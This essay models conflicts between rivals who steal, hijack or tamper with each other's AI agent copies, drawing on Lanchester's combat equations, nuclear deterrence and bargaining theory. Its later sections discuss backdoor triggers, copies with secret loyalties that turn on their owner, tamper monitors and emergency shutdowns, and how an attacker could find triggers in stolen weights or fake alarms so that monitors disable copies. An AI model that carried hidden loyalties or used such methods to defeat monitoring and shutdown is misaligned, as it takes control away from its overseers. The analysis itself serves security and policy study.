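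The number of copies that a given amount of hardware can run is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 processors for running models, which produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the number of tokens in a person's working day gives a number of human-equivalent workers, but the result depends on how those tokens are counted. A person's thoughts come to about 240,000 tokens a day, while GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human programming. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. N is therefore too uncertain for the model to predict who would win, though the model is still useful for comparing methods.

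Better models also tend to need more processing power per copy. If each stolen copy took twice as much as one of A's own, A could run only 50 of them, for a force of 100, and would gain nothing from the theft. A could try distilling the stolen model, which means training a smaller model on its answers. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with smaller models distilled from it. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3 per cent, but only 49.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 per cent. Distillation may therefore preserve most of a stolen model's ability at some kinds of work and lose a lot of it at others.

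### When numbers matter more than quality

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Lanchester (1916) argued that doubling the size of an army with guns more than doubles its strength. When soldiers fought with swords, each man faced roughly one opponent, so a general with twice as many men could not bring many more of them into the fighting line. Riflemen can all fire at once, so the larger side does more damage and each of its members comes under less fire. The simple count leaves out any such effect, because it treats twenty copies as worth exactly twice as much as ten.

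MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let x and y be the numbers of units that A and B have left, and let a and b now be the number of enemy units that each of A's and B's units puts out of action in a given time. Then

dx/dt = −b × y and dy/dt = −a × x

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × x² − b × y² stays the same throughout the battle. If that quantity is positive, x can never reach zero, so A wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

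Lanchester gives the example of a machine-gunner who can do as much damage as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law, replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen would take 250 of these gunners, rather than about 63 (a sixteenth of 1,000), because the enemy would concentrate its fire on fewer people and each gunner would last a shorter time.

If two rivals have equally good copies, 80 on one side and 100 on the other, their strengths under the square law are 6,400 and 10,000. If the smaller side destroys 10 of the other's copies, the strengths become 6,400 and 8,100. If it hijacks 10 instead, each side has 90 copies and a strength of 8,100.

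The law makes hijacking more valuable relative to theft, because hijacking gives the attacker more copies, while theft only improves their quality. In the main example, A and B start with strengths of 10,000 and 20,000. A then hijacks 20 of B's copies, which gives it 120 copies of mixed quality. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average quality times the square of its total number, so A's strength rises to 16,800 and B's falls to 12,800. By the simple count, B would still be ahead, 160 to 140.

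| How A draws level with B | Copies needed, simple count | Copies needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying B's copies | 50 | 30 |
| Hijacking B's copies | 25 | 15 |

These figures are rounded up to whole copies. Theft also makes the two sides equal under both rules, provided A can run the stolen model on all its hardware. Theft therefore has the same effect as hijacking 25 copies by the simple count, but only about 14 under the square law. If the stolen model needed twice as much hardware per copy, switching to it would halve A's strength, from 10,000 to 5,000.

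Copies that fail but stay in the field can still help B somewhat. Suppose 20 of B's copies do nothing, but A keeps attacking them along with the rest. MacKay's formula then gives B a strength of 16,000, compared with 12,800 if A had destroyed those copies. An attacker that knows which copies it has corrupted could ignore them and gain as much as if it had destroyed them.

Lanchester's main lesson was that dividing an army can weaken it. If 1,000 men fight two groups of 500, one after the other, they destroy both and lose only 293 of their own, although the total numbers are equal. An owner that splits its copies into groups with separate credentials, to limit hijacking, avoids this disadvantage because the groups can still act at the same time. Under Lanchester's law, division weakens a force only if a rival can fight it one part at a time.

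### Why the square law may not fit AI agents

The law fits even human battles poorly. MacKay reports that attempts to fit it to the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes were only partly successful. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay also cites, implies that strength grows with number to the power of about 0.7, so doubling a force would make it only about 1.6 times as strong. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air campaigns, the kind of fighting Lanchester was writing about, don't follow the square law either. Their data show a consistent difference between attacking and defending, which the law treats alike. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the mismatch between Lanchester models and recorded battles to the large role of chance in combat.

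Under the square law, numbers count twice because each unit does damage and also takes effort to remove. But if B's AI agents are copies that all share one set of credentials, a single successful attack can remove them all. Adding a copy then increases B's output without making B harder to defeat.

A unit is also harder to define for software than for soldiers. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person. Suppose the same processors could instead run 50 million copies at human speed. Under the simple count, the two forces are equal, but under the square law the slower one is fifty times as strong. That is hard to believe when both run on the same machines, which a rival could attack.

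An attacker that has to search for hidden copies is like a gunner firing at random into an area. MacKay explains that such gunners hit more of the enemy when more are there, so a force's strength depends on its number rather than the square of its number. Turla's hackers searched in much the same way when they scanned the internet for Iranian implants.

A force's strength might even grow more slowly than its number of agents. In an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers could run into limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Trammell is writing about research, but a large force of agents would also have to coordinate.

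If the copies on both sides are equally good and the larger force wins, a side with 80 copies facing 100 must destroy 20 or hijack 10 to draw level, whichever rule is right.

### How long the change lasts

A large change that lasts an hour may matter less than a small one that lasts a month. A rough way to allow for this is to multiply the change in B's lead by the number of days it lasts. In a conflict of 30 days, the main example might go like this:

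- A hijacks 20 copies, which cuts B's lead by 80, but B cancels their credentials after two days. The total is 160.
- A destroys 20 copies, which cuts B's lead by 40, and B can't replace the hardware in time. The total is 1,200.
- A steals the weights and runs them on all its hardware, which cuts B's lead by 100 throughout. The total is 3,000.

Since hijacking moves the balance twice as far each day, it has to last more than half as long as destruction to have a larger total effect. Hijacking would have the larger effect here if B had spare machines and could restart the destroyed copies within a day, because destruction would then total only 40. A hijacker might also destroy the machines just before losing them. That would cut B's lead by 80 for two days and by 40 for the other 28, a total of 1,280.

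These totals weight every day equally, which suits a long contest better than a short one. Commanding the right copies for two hours at the right moment could decide a war but would add very little to the total.

Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, studied timing by combining Lanchester's equations with an epidemic model. Malware spreads through a side's units while they fight. Infected units do less damage, and repaired units recover fully and can't catch the same malware again. They ran the model many times under randomly chosen conditions. The malware changed which side won in a significant share of the runs, and it generally narrowed the stronger side's advantage.

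The attack worked best when the number of infected units peaked during the fighting. If the attacker started too early, the defender had time to make repairs, and if the attacker started too late, the malware had reached few units when the battle began. So the fastest-spreading malware was not always the best choice. Prompt repairs could even hurt the defender by slowing the spread so that infections peaked during the battle instead of before it.

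Draeger and Öttl had no data from real conflicts to compare with their model, so their results don't show how often malware would decide a real battle. An attacker that corrupts an AI agent's weights before the owner copies them also doesn't have to wait for the fault to spread.

Stolen weights also lose value as A's alternatives improve, even if B makes no progress, because A gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best model it could otherwise run. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a leading model's weights aren't worth much more than an open model's if the open one is only a couple of months behind.

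Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. It also finds that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. A thief might therefore expect a stolen model to stay ahead of any model the thief could download for four to seven months. If the advantage shrank steadily, it would average half its initial size over that period. Nobody knows how to convert index points into the quality numbers used here, so these figures give a rough duration for the advantage but not a force.

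The gain could instead grow if the thief used the stolen model for AI research. Banerjee imagines a thief taking an unreleased model that makes such research five times as fast. The thief would keep the resulting improvements even after the stolen weights became outdated.

With tampering, the balance can change again when the owner finds out. Suppose B learns that 20 of its 100 copies have changed sides, but not which ones. It can leave them all running, with 80 working for it and 20 against it, or shut them all down and have nothing. By the simple count, B should shut everything down only if more than half have turned. But a few disloyal copies in trusted positions could do far more harm than their number suggests, which might justify a shutdown when far fewer have turned.

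### When one attack prepares another

The effects of separate attacks often add up. If A steals the weights and also hijacks 20 copies, it has 120 copies of quality 2, for a force of 240 against B's 160.

One attack can also make the next more likely to succeed, as when a thief rehearses a hijacking on its stolen copy. Suppose rehearsal raises the chance of hijacking 20 copies from 10% to 50%. Success would cut B's lead by 80, so rehearsal raises the average effect of an attempt from 8 to 40. The theft is then worth 32 even if A already has an AI as good as B's, a case in which the basic model gives theft no value. The probabilities are guesses, but this indirect benefit could be the main reason for evenly matched rivals to steal weights.

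Hijacking can also lead to theft. If A captures one of B's machines and takes over the copy running on it, B's lead shrinks by 4. If A can read the full weights on that machine, it can run them on its other hundred machines too, and B's lead shrinks by 104.

A backdoor in all of B's copies could have an even larger effect. If the trigger made every copy accept A's orders, A would have a force of 300 and B would have none, as long as A stayed in command.

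Some of these methods interfere with each other. A can't hijack copies it has already destroyed. And if B notices a hijacking, it may retrain its agents, which could remove the weaknesses A found by studying the stolen weights.

### Do borderline cases undermine the comparison?

Comparing theft, hijacking and tampering is still informative even though many attacks mix them. The model depends only on what A gains and what B loses, so it can be applied to a mixed attack without classifying it.

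| Case | A's gain | B's loss | Change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seizes 20 of B's machines, erases B's agent and runs its own | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A runs 20 copies of B's model on machines that B had left idle | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A distils B's model and raises its own quality from 1 to 1.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A damages 20 of B's copies so that each does half as much work | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 copies with a secret loyalty to A begin to act on it | 40 | 40 | 80 |

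Two of these cases involve taking over machines, but they move the balance by different amounts. Taking over idle machines doesn't have the double effect of an ordinary hijacking, because B wasn't getting any work from them. Seizing machines and erasing B's agent has only part of that effect, because A replaces that agent with a worse one of its own.

The increase to 1.5 from distillation is invented, but Epoch AI's evidence suggests a partial gain. Epoch AI judges that distillation probably lets a company match a leading model with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Distillation slightly resembles hijacking because, as CNAS notes, the answers come from the American companies' own hardware, which leaves the Chinese developers' limited computing power free for other work. CNAS adds that once one developer has distilled a model, others can distil from the result,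 so the owner may face several stronger rivals.

The objection is stronger for secret loyalties, because the share of copies that obey depends on the order. A copy loyal to A might carry out every order B gives it for years and then refuse the one that would hurt A. If 20 such copies refused to fight A, B's force would be 160 against A but still 200 against any other rival. If those copies also joined A, A's force would rise to 140. B would still measure its own force as 200 in tests that used ordinary orders or orders to act against someone else.

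## Which method does most harm to an agent's ability to retaliate?

Tampering can do the most harm, because one fault in the weights can disable every copy an agent holds in reserve and the backups that would replace them. Hijacking a copy does more harm than destroying it, and a hijacker can take the whole reserve if all the copies get their orders from one place. Theft leaves the reserve intact but helps a rival find its weaknesses. These answers are inferences from nuclear strategy and simple arithmetic.

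### Why deterrence depends on what would be left

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state deters a surprise attack only with the weapons it could still use afterwards, which he called a capability to strike second. He disagreed with the many Western commentators in the 1950s who believed that two nuclear-armed states would automatically deter each other, because even a large arsenal doesn't deter a surprise attack that could destroy it on the ground.

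One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside the bomb crater. Even then, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

Survival is also only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force must clear:

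1. Operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms.
2. Survive the enemy's attack.
3. Make the decision to retaliate and communicate it.
4. Reach enemy territory.
5. Get past the enemy's fighters and missiles.
6. Destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A force has to clear all five wartime hurdles. With an independent 90 per cent chance at each, it would succeed only 59 per cent of the time. A weapon that is good at one may be bad at another. Missile submarines are hard to find and so likely to survive, but Wohlstetter warned that an enemy could jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send them orders.

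In a joint interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a second strike. A state could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build defences that stop the surviving weapons. Hijacking and tampering work mostly like an attack on the networks. Theft mostly helps with defence, because a rival that has studied agent B's weights can practise against B's methods and repair its own flaws that B's copies would exploit.

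### A reserve of 100 copies

Suppose agent B keeps 100 copies in reserve and needs at least 10 of them to retaliate. Agent A attacks, and each copy has a 0.8 probability of being destroyed, independently of the others. On average 20 survive, and the probability that at least 10 survive is about 99.8 per cent. With a reserve of 50, that probability would be only 56 per cent, so a larger reserve makes B much more likely to be able to retaliate after this kind of attack.

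Dispersal helps too, because it stops one weapon from destroying many copies, but Wohlstetter thought it was worth the money only up to a point. A squadron of bombers might cost $500 million over five years, and one missile costing $16 million might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Likewise, B should keep adding sites only while a new site costs less than A's means of destroying it.

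Saved weights protect an AI agent's existence more than its ability to retaliate, because rebuilding takes longer than retaliating. Unlike a bomber force, an agent can restart destroyed copies from these backups. Some writers on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence conclude that such an agent might accept losing 99 per cent of its forces, as long as its enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild. But if the agent needs a month to find hardware for its backups, they don't help it strike back this week.

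The 99.8 per cent also depends on the copies failing independently, and identical copies may not. Let c be the chance that all the copies share a flaw that A can use to disable them together, and let S be the chance that enough copies would survive if there were no such flaw. B's chance of being able to retaliate is then

R = (1 − c) × S

If c is 10 per cent, R is 0.9 × 0.998, or about 90 per cent. Doubling the reserve to 200 copies brings S very close to 1, but R still can't rise above 90 per cent. Restoring lost copies from the same weights doesn't help either, because the restored copies have the same flaw.

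Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to Wohlstetter, accepted that deterrence rests on "what we would have left" and concluded that the force must be overwhelming. A larger force is a reasonable answer to destruction, but A can disable extra copies without extra effort if they share the same flaw.

A flaw is less dangerous if differences between the copies' memories and instructions stop it from working every time. If it independently disabled each copy with a probability of 0.5, B's chance of being able to retaliate would be about 95 per cent with 100 copies and more than 99.9 per cent with 200. The limit of 90 per cent applies only when the copies all fail together.

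### How common are shared flaws?

The 10 per cent figure is invented, but nuclear weapons provide some evidence that a fault can affect a whole class of trusted weapons. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) found that a third of the warhead designs America had deployed since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. Their designers had thought all these weapons reliable and adequately tested when they entered service. Nuclear tests revealed the problem in three-quarters of the cases.

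Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore, a laboratory that designs warheads, and argued against tighter limits on testing. They also acknowledged that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. Their figures don't show how many of the faults would have stopped a warhead from exploding, so we can't use them to set a value for c.

The W47, the warhead on America's first missile submarines, is a clearer case. It had a safety wire in its core to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and a mechanism pulled the wire out to arm the weapon. After long storage, the wire tended to break as it came out. For a while much of the submarine fleet carried defective warheads, and hiding the submarines in the ocean did not protect against this defect.

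These faults were accidents. A tamperer would want a fault that appears only when B tries to retaliate, and B can't fully test for such a fault without attacking A.

Miller and colleagues say that nobody can remanufacture an old warhead exactly, because materials, suppliers and workers change. When the United States remanufactured the W68 warhead, its yield was lower than the designers had predicted, and they couldn't explain why. B can copy its weights perfectly, so it avoids errors of that kind, but it also copies any fault in the original.

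### When hijacking is worse than destruction

A destroyed copy can't retaliate, but it also can't get in the way. A hijacked copy might attack a loyal one, jam its communications or send it a false order to stand down. If each hijacked copy blocks k loyal copies, the number of B's 100 reserve copies that are still free to act is

100 − h × (1 + k)

where h is the number that A has hijacked. If k is 1, hijacking 50 copies leaves B with none, since the other 50 are all blocked. Destroying 80 copies leaves 20 free to act, which is twice as many as B needs. To bring B below 10, A must destroy 91 copies or hijack 46.

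The two methods also work well together. Suppose A destroys 60 copies and then hijacks 16 of the remaining 40. Those 16 block another 16, which leaves 8. Without the hijacking, A would have had to destroy 31 more.

The result depends heavily on k. If B isolates its copies so well that a hijacked one can't affect the others, k is 0 and hijacking does no more harm to the reserve than destruction. If one copy can send a convincing stand-down order to all the others, k is 99 and a single hijacking is enough.

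Even a brief hijacking may stop B from retaliating, because delaying B's order gives A time to find and destroy the copies that survived its first attack.

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control over nuclear and conventional forces. But Lindsay also stresses how hard it is to enter a nuclear command system remotely and control it in secret. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons aren't on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. An agent's copies are software, and most need a network to be useful, so hijacking is probably a greater threat to them than to warheads.

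Dormant backups offer some protection. A can't give orders to a copy that isn't running, so B could cancel the stolen credentials and start clean copies under new ones. But dormant copies need an order to start, and they may never receive it if A controls the channel it travels through.

### What theft reveals about the reserve

A thief who copies B's weights leaves all 100 reserve copies in place, but may learn how much evidence B needs to conclude that it is under attack. A could use this to plan an attack that B wouldn't recognise until it was too late.

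A can also search the stolen weights for an input that makes every copy fail. Suppose this raises the chance that A has a usable shared flaw from 2 to 10 per cent. B's chance of being able to retaliate then falls from about 98 to 90 per cent, although B hasn't lost any copies. If B learns of the theft, it can retrain the reserve, but it then has to rely on less-tested weights.

Backups make theft more likely. If each site that stores the full weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking them, ten sites give A an 18 per cent chance of getting a copy, and twenty sites give it a 33 per cent chance. B could encrypt the backups and keep the key elsewhere. A thief would then get only an unreadable file, but B couldn't restart its forces if an attack destroyed the key or cut off whoever held it.

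### Locks that can stop their owner

Nuclear planners faced a similar problem with weapons that an enemy might capture. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, calls it the always/never dilemma. Weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If a president lets junior commanders launch, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by cutting off the president, but a confused or disloyal commander might launch without good reason.

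A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to put such locks on all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed with NATO commands. The attached advice from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sets out four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

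1. Stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that has seized it.

A lock against hijacking has the fourth aim. Wiesner said that the locks of 1962 couldn't fully achieve it, because that would also require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Later designs came closer, since too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would leave the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilt it.

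B could build its copies and machines to act only on orders that carry a valid cryptographic signature. But a captured copy is easier to break than a captured warhead, because A can duplicate the file and try a different method on each duplicate. Limiting the number of wrong codes does little if A can start again with a fresh file. The signature check therefore has to be in tamper-resistant hardware, or in a separate system that controls the machines and access rights.

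Wiesner also acknowledged that a locked weapon wouldn't work if the code didn't arrive from a higher headquarters. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent", leaving its owner unable to respond. If other states think a clever first strike would cause this, they have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis.

Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of hijacking B's whole reserve, and a lock would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. The lock improves B's chance of retaliating only if it blocks a genuine order less than about 9 per cent of the time. B might accept a lock that blocks genuine orders more often than this, because the lock also stops A from turning B's weapons on somebody else.

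The best choice may differ between parts of a force. For decades the US Navy didn't put these locks on its submarine missiles, because an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine at sea and getting a code to one was difficult. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part. By the same reasoning, locks are more useful to B on copies that work inside other people's networks than on copies in its own guarded buildings.

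People also bypass locks that get in their way. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent shortcuts that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. The code at American missile silos was reportedly set to eight zeros for years, though the Air Force has denied this. An agent's operators might similarly store a signing key on every machine so that a broken link couldn't stop them, and a hijacker would then need to capture only one machine.

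### Monitors and emergency shutdowns

Analysts of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents propose pairing each agent with a second one that watches it for tampering. The monitor would check files for changes, look for unusual processor use, examine the agent's memory and test its behaviour from time to time. To make the monitor harder to corrupt, its designers could give it different weights, a narrower task and no shared memory. An attacker would then have to compromise two separate systems. The analysts don't think any of this would guarantee safety.

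They also propose two kinds of emergency shutdown. In one, the monitor destroys the agent when it detects tampering. In the other, the owner sends a secret trigger, which is in effect a backdoor the owner has planted in its own agent. A rival that learned the trigger could shut down the reserve, and could hijack it if the trigger also let its holder give orders. A could search stolen weights for the trigger.

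The analysts want automatic monitors to shut an agent down when in doubt. This makes sense for a hacking agent inside an enemy network, where losing control of the agent could be much worse than failing in its task. It suits a retaliatory reserve less well. A could fake signs of tampering, and B's own monitors would then destroy the copies that A's weapons had missed. If all the copies have the same kind of monitor, they all share this weakness.

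B could limit the damage by letting monitors disconnect suspicious copies instead of erasing them, and by capping how many they may disconnect without B's approval. With a cap of 10, a false alarm would leave 90 of the 100 copies in service. At least 10 of those would survive A's attack about 99 per cent of the time, so the false alarm would do little harm to B's ability to retaliate. But the monitors couldn't act alone against a hijacking that had already spread to half the reserve.

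### Different models, separate controls

Lindsay recommends redundancy and variety as general defences for nuclear command systems. Redundancy means having spare sensors, links and weapons. Variety means using different kinds of system, so that an attack on one kind doesn't work on all of them. For B, variety would mean running part of the reserve on a separately trained second model.

In this table, each copy again has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed, and each model has a separate 10 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all its copies.

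| Reserve | Chance that at least 10 copies can retaliate |
|---|---|
| 100 copies of one model | 89.8 per cent |
| 200 copies of one model | 90.0 per cent |
| 50 copies of each of two models | 90.8 per cent |
| 100 copies of each of two models | 99.0 per cent |

Dividing the same 100 copies between two models helps little. If one model fails, B has only 50 working copies left to face A's attack, which is often too few. The gain is large when either half could retaliate alone. Doubling the reserve of copies adds almost nothing with one model but about eight percentage points with two.

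These figures are based on the assumption that the flaws are unrelated, which is optimistic if both models learned from the same public web pages or came from the same developer. A 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw would limit B to 95 per cent, however many copies it had. B also has to pay for both models, and Lindsay notes that varied systems are much harder to make work together.

Different weapons can still depend on one authority. The United States keeps its nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but only the president can order their use, as far as the public knows. Goldstein and Salib call this a single point of potential failure and consider two remedies. The country could let more people order a launch, or it could build a "dead hand" that launches automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop it. They regard both as extraordinarily dangerous.

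An AI agent could use either remedy, with similar dangers. Suppose B divides its reserve into ten groups and lets each decide for itself whether to retaliate. A can no longer prevent retaliation by taking over one command centre. But if each group has an independent 1 per cent chance of striking by mistake in a crisis, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one will. With a dead hand, a war could start because a link broke or because a rival or third party blocked the signal.

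The defence website War on the Rocks argues that no command system can be both flexible enough for war and tightly controlled enough to prevent unauthorised launches. B could still improve both flexibility and control by dividing the authority to retaliate among several key holders and requiring some of them to agree. Suppose each key holder has a 20 per cent chance of failing to approve a genuine order, because A has destroyed, blocked or corrupted it, and a 10 per cent chance of approving a false one.

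| Who must approve | Genuine order blocked | False order accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Both of two | 36 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Any three of five | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |

Requiring two key holders to both approve an order makes false orders rarer but blocks genuine ones more often. Wohlstetter had a similar worry about American missiles in Europe that needed the consent of two governments, which might read the evidence differently or put their own interests first. Requiring approval from any three of five key holders reduces both risks, because B can lose two and still retaliate, while A has to corrupt three to send a false order.

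The advantage disappears if one attack can corrupt all five key holders. If they are copies of the same model, or get their information from the same source, A may be able to deceive all of them in the same way. They also have to communicate during an attack, and waiting for three answers takes longer than waiting for one. To save time, B could let them approve reversible steps, such as moving copies and preparing weapons, before they agree on the strike itself. American bombers used a similar procedure in the 1950s. They took off on a warning with orders to turn back unless they received a further instruction to continue, so an enemy could have made them turn back by blocking that instruction.

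## How does each method change what the rivals believe, and the risk of war?

An owner that discovers a theft of its weights may attack before the thief can use them. If the theft stays secret, or if the rival has tampered with the owner's copies, the owner overrates its own strength and may refuse a deal it should accept. A visible hijacking shows both sides the new balance of power, which makes a deal easier to find, but it also gives the owner a reason to strike before it loses more copies. These are inferences from theories about states and from an experiment with human players.

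### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

War harms both sides, so two rivals who could foresee its outcome would do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rivals sometimes fight anyway. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

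Fearon finds two main reasons why rational players might still fight. One is that they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If both players are sure they would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by comparing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength to win concessions, or by hiding it to keep an advantage in battle.

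This happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the attack beforehand would have spoiled it.

The other reason is that a rival whose power is growing can't bind itself to keep today's terms. The declining side may then start a preventive war, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon gives less weight to a third possibility, that the rivals want something they can't divide, because they can usually add money or other concessions to the deal.

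### A theft that the owner discovers

Suppose agent B would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today. Agent A has just stolen B's weights but needs a year to install hardware that can run them. After that, the odds will be even. The two have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. War still costs each side $20, and whoever wins a war this year takes both sums.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × $200 − $20, or $140. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year A will be able to limit B to $30, which is what B could expect from a war with even odds over $100. Waiting is therefore worth at most $130, so B attacks.

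Both would do better if A gave B all of this year's money and half of next year's. B would get $150, and A would get $50 instead of the $20 it can expect from war. But A will have no reason to hand over next year's $50 once it is strong enough to keep more.

B's motive to attack depends on the delay between the theft and its effect. If A has idle hardware and can run the stolen model at once, the balance shifts before B can respond, and B has to bargain with an equal. So a theft that B knows about is most dangerous when A still has to build or buy the hardware. B also has less reason to attack if it expects to regain its lead soon with a better model.

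Theft can also make the thief less likely to start a war. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that can keep stealing its rival's weights may never fall far enough behind to want a preventive attack, though it might lack the hardware to compete even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Fearon notes that a rising state may even have a reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and theft transfers some of that strength without the state's consent.

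### A theft that stays secret

If B doesn't know about the theft, it has no reason to attack over it. The risk of war comes later, when A is running the stolen model and the odds are even, but B still thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. B believes that war over $100 is worth nothing to A, since 0.2 × $100 − $20 is zero, so it may offer A only $10. A would do better to fight, because war at even odds is worth $30 to it, but B may take A's refusal for a bluff.

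A can correct this mistake more easily after a theft than after tampering. It could send B a checksum of the stolen file, which B could compare with its own. A would still have the model afterwards, although B might retrain its agents. A would also have to wait until its hardware was ready, because revealing the theft earlier would give B a reason for preventive war.

### When both sides can see the hijacking

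Now suppose the odds are even until A openly hijacks some of B's copies, which raises A's chance of winning to 65 per cent. War over $100 is then worth $45 to A and $15 to B. They can still agree on any split that gives each side at least that much, and B has a good reason to concede something.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) make a similar point in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* about hacking the networks that control nuclear weapons. Most analysts worry that a victim that notices the intrusion will launch its weapons before it loses the use of them. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this is a danger, but point out that the victim has also learned that it is weaker than it thought, which might encourage it to compromise.

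A compromise may not last, however. B can often cancel the hijacker's access within days, and Gartzke and Lindsay warn that a state can repudiate a deal once the advantage that forced it is gone. If A expects this, it has a reason to use the hijacked copies immediately instead of bargaining with them. B may also not know how many copies it has lost. If it fears losing the rest, it has a reason to use them while it still controls them.

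The risk of war grows when whoever moves first can hijack the other's copies. If striking first gave either side a 75 per cent chance of winning in Fearon's example, each could expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of the $100 would give both that much. If the chance were only 65 per cent, each side would need at least $45. Some splits would still be acceptable to both, but the range would shrink from $30–$70 to $45–$55.

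Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they mostly leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems harder to solve. In a later essay, he also questions whether AI could make a nuclear first strike work, since the other side could take countermeasures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this view but adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

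### Tampering creates an advantage that nobody can reveal

Hidden tampering leaves the two sides with different estimates of who would win. If A has corrupted B's copies and knows it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it won't accept less than $75. B still believes the odds are even and won't accept less than $30, so there is no deal. With these war costs, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent. If A's chance were 80 per cent, a deal would still exist, but the bargaining range would shrink from $40 to $10.

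A can't solve the problem by telling B the truth, because B would then look for the fault and repair it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A state can show off nuclear weapons because an enemy that knows about them still can't stop them all, which is why the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square. Hacking tools depend on the victim not knowing about them. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

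Secret access to a rival's nuclear command network is useful for fighting a war but bad for preventing one. The side that has it knows it doesn't need to back down, while the other side feels safe escalating. The victim's allies may also take risks because they rely on protection that no longer works.

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible results of such an attack by whether it worked and what the victim noticed.

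| What the victim notices | If nobody has compromised its network | If a rival has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war, because the victim relies on weapons that may not work |
| A compromise that it can't fix in time | The rival can bluff, or the victim may strike early | The rival can demand concessions, or the victim may strike early |
| A compromise that it thinks it has fixed | Growing mistrust | Growing mistrust |

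These are predictions from theory, and secrecy makes them hard to check against real cases. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the risk of war to be highest between a strong state and a weak one, because the strong state can break in and the weak one may not notice.

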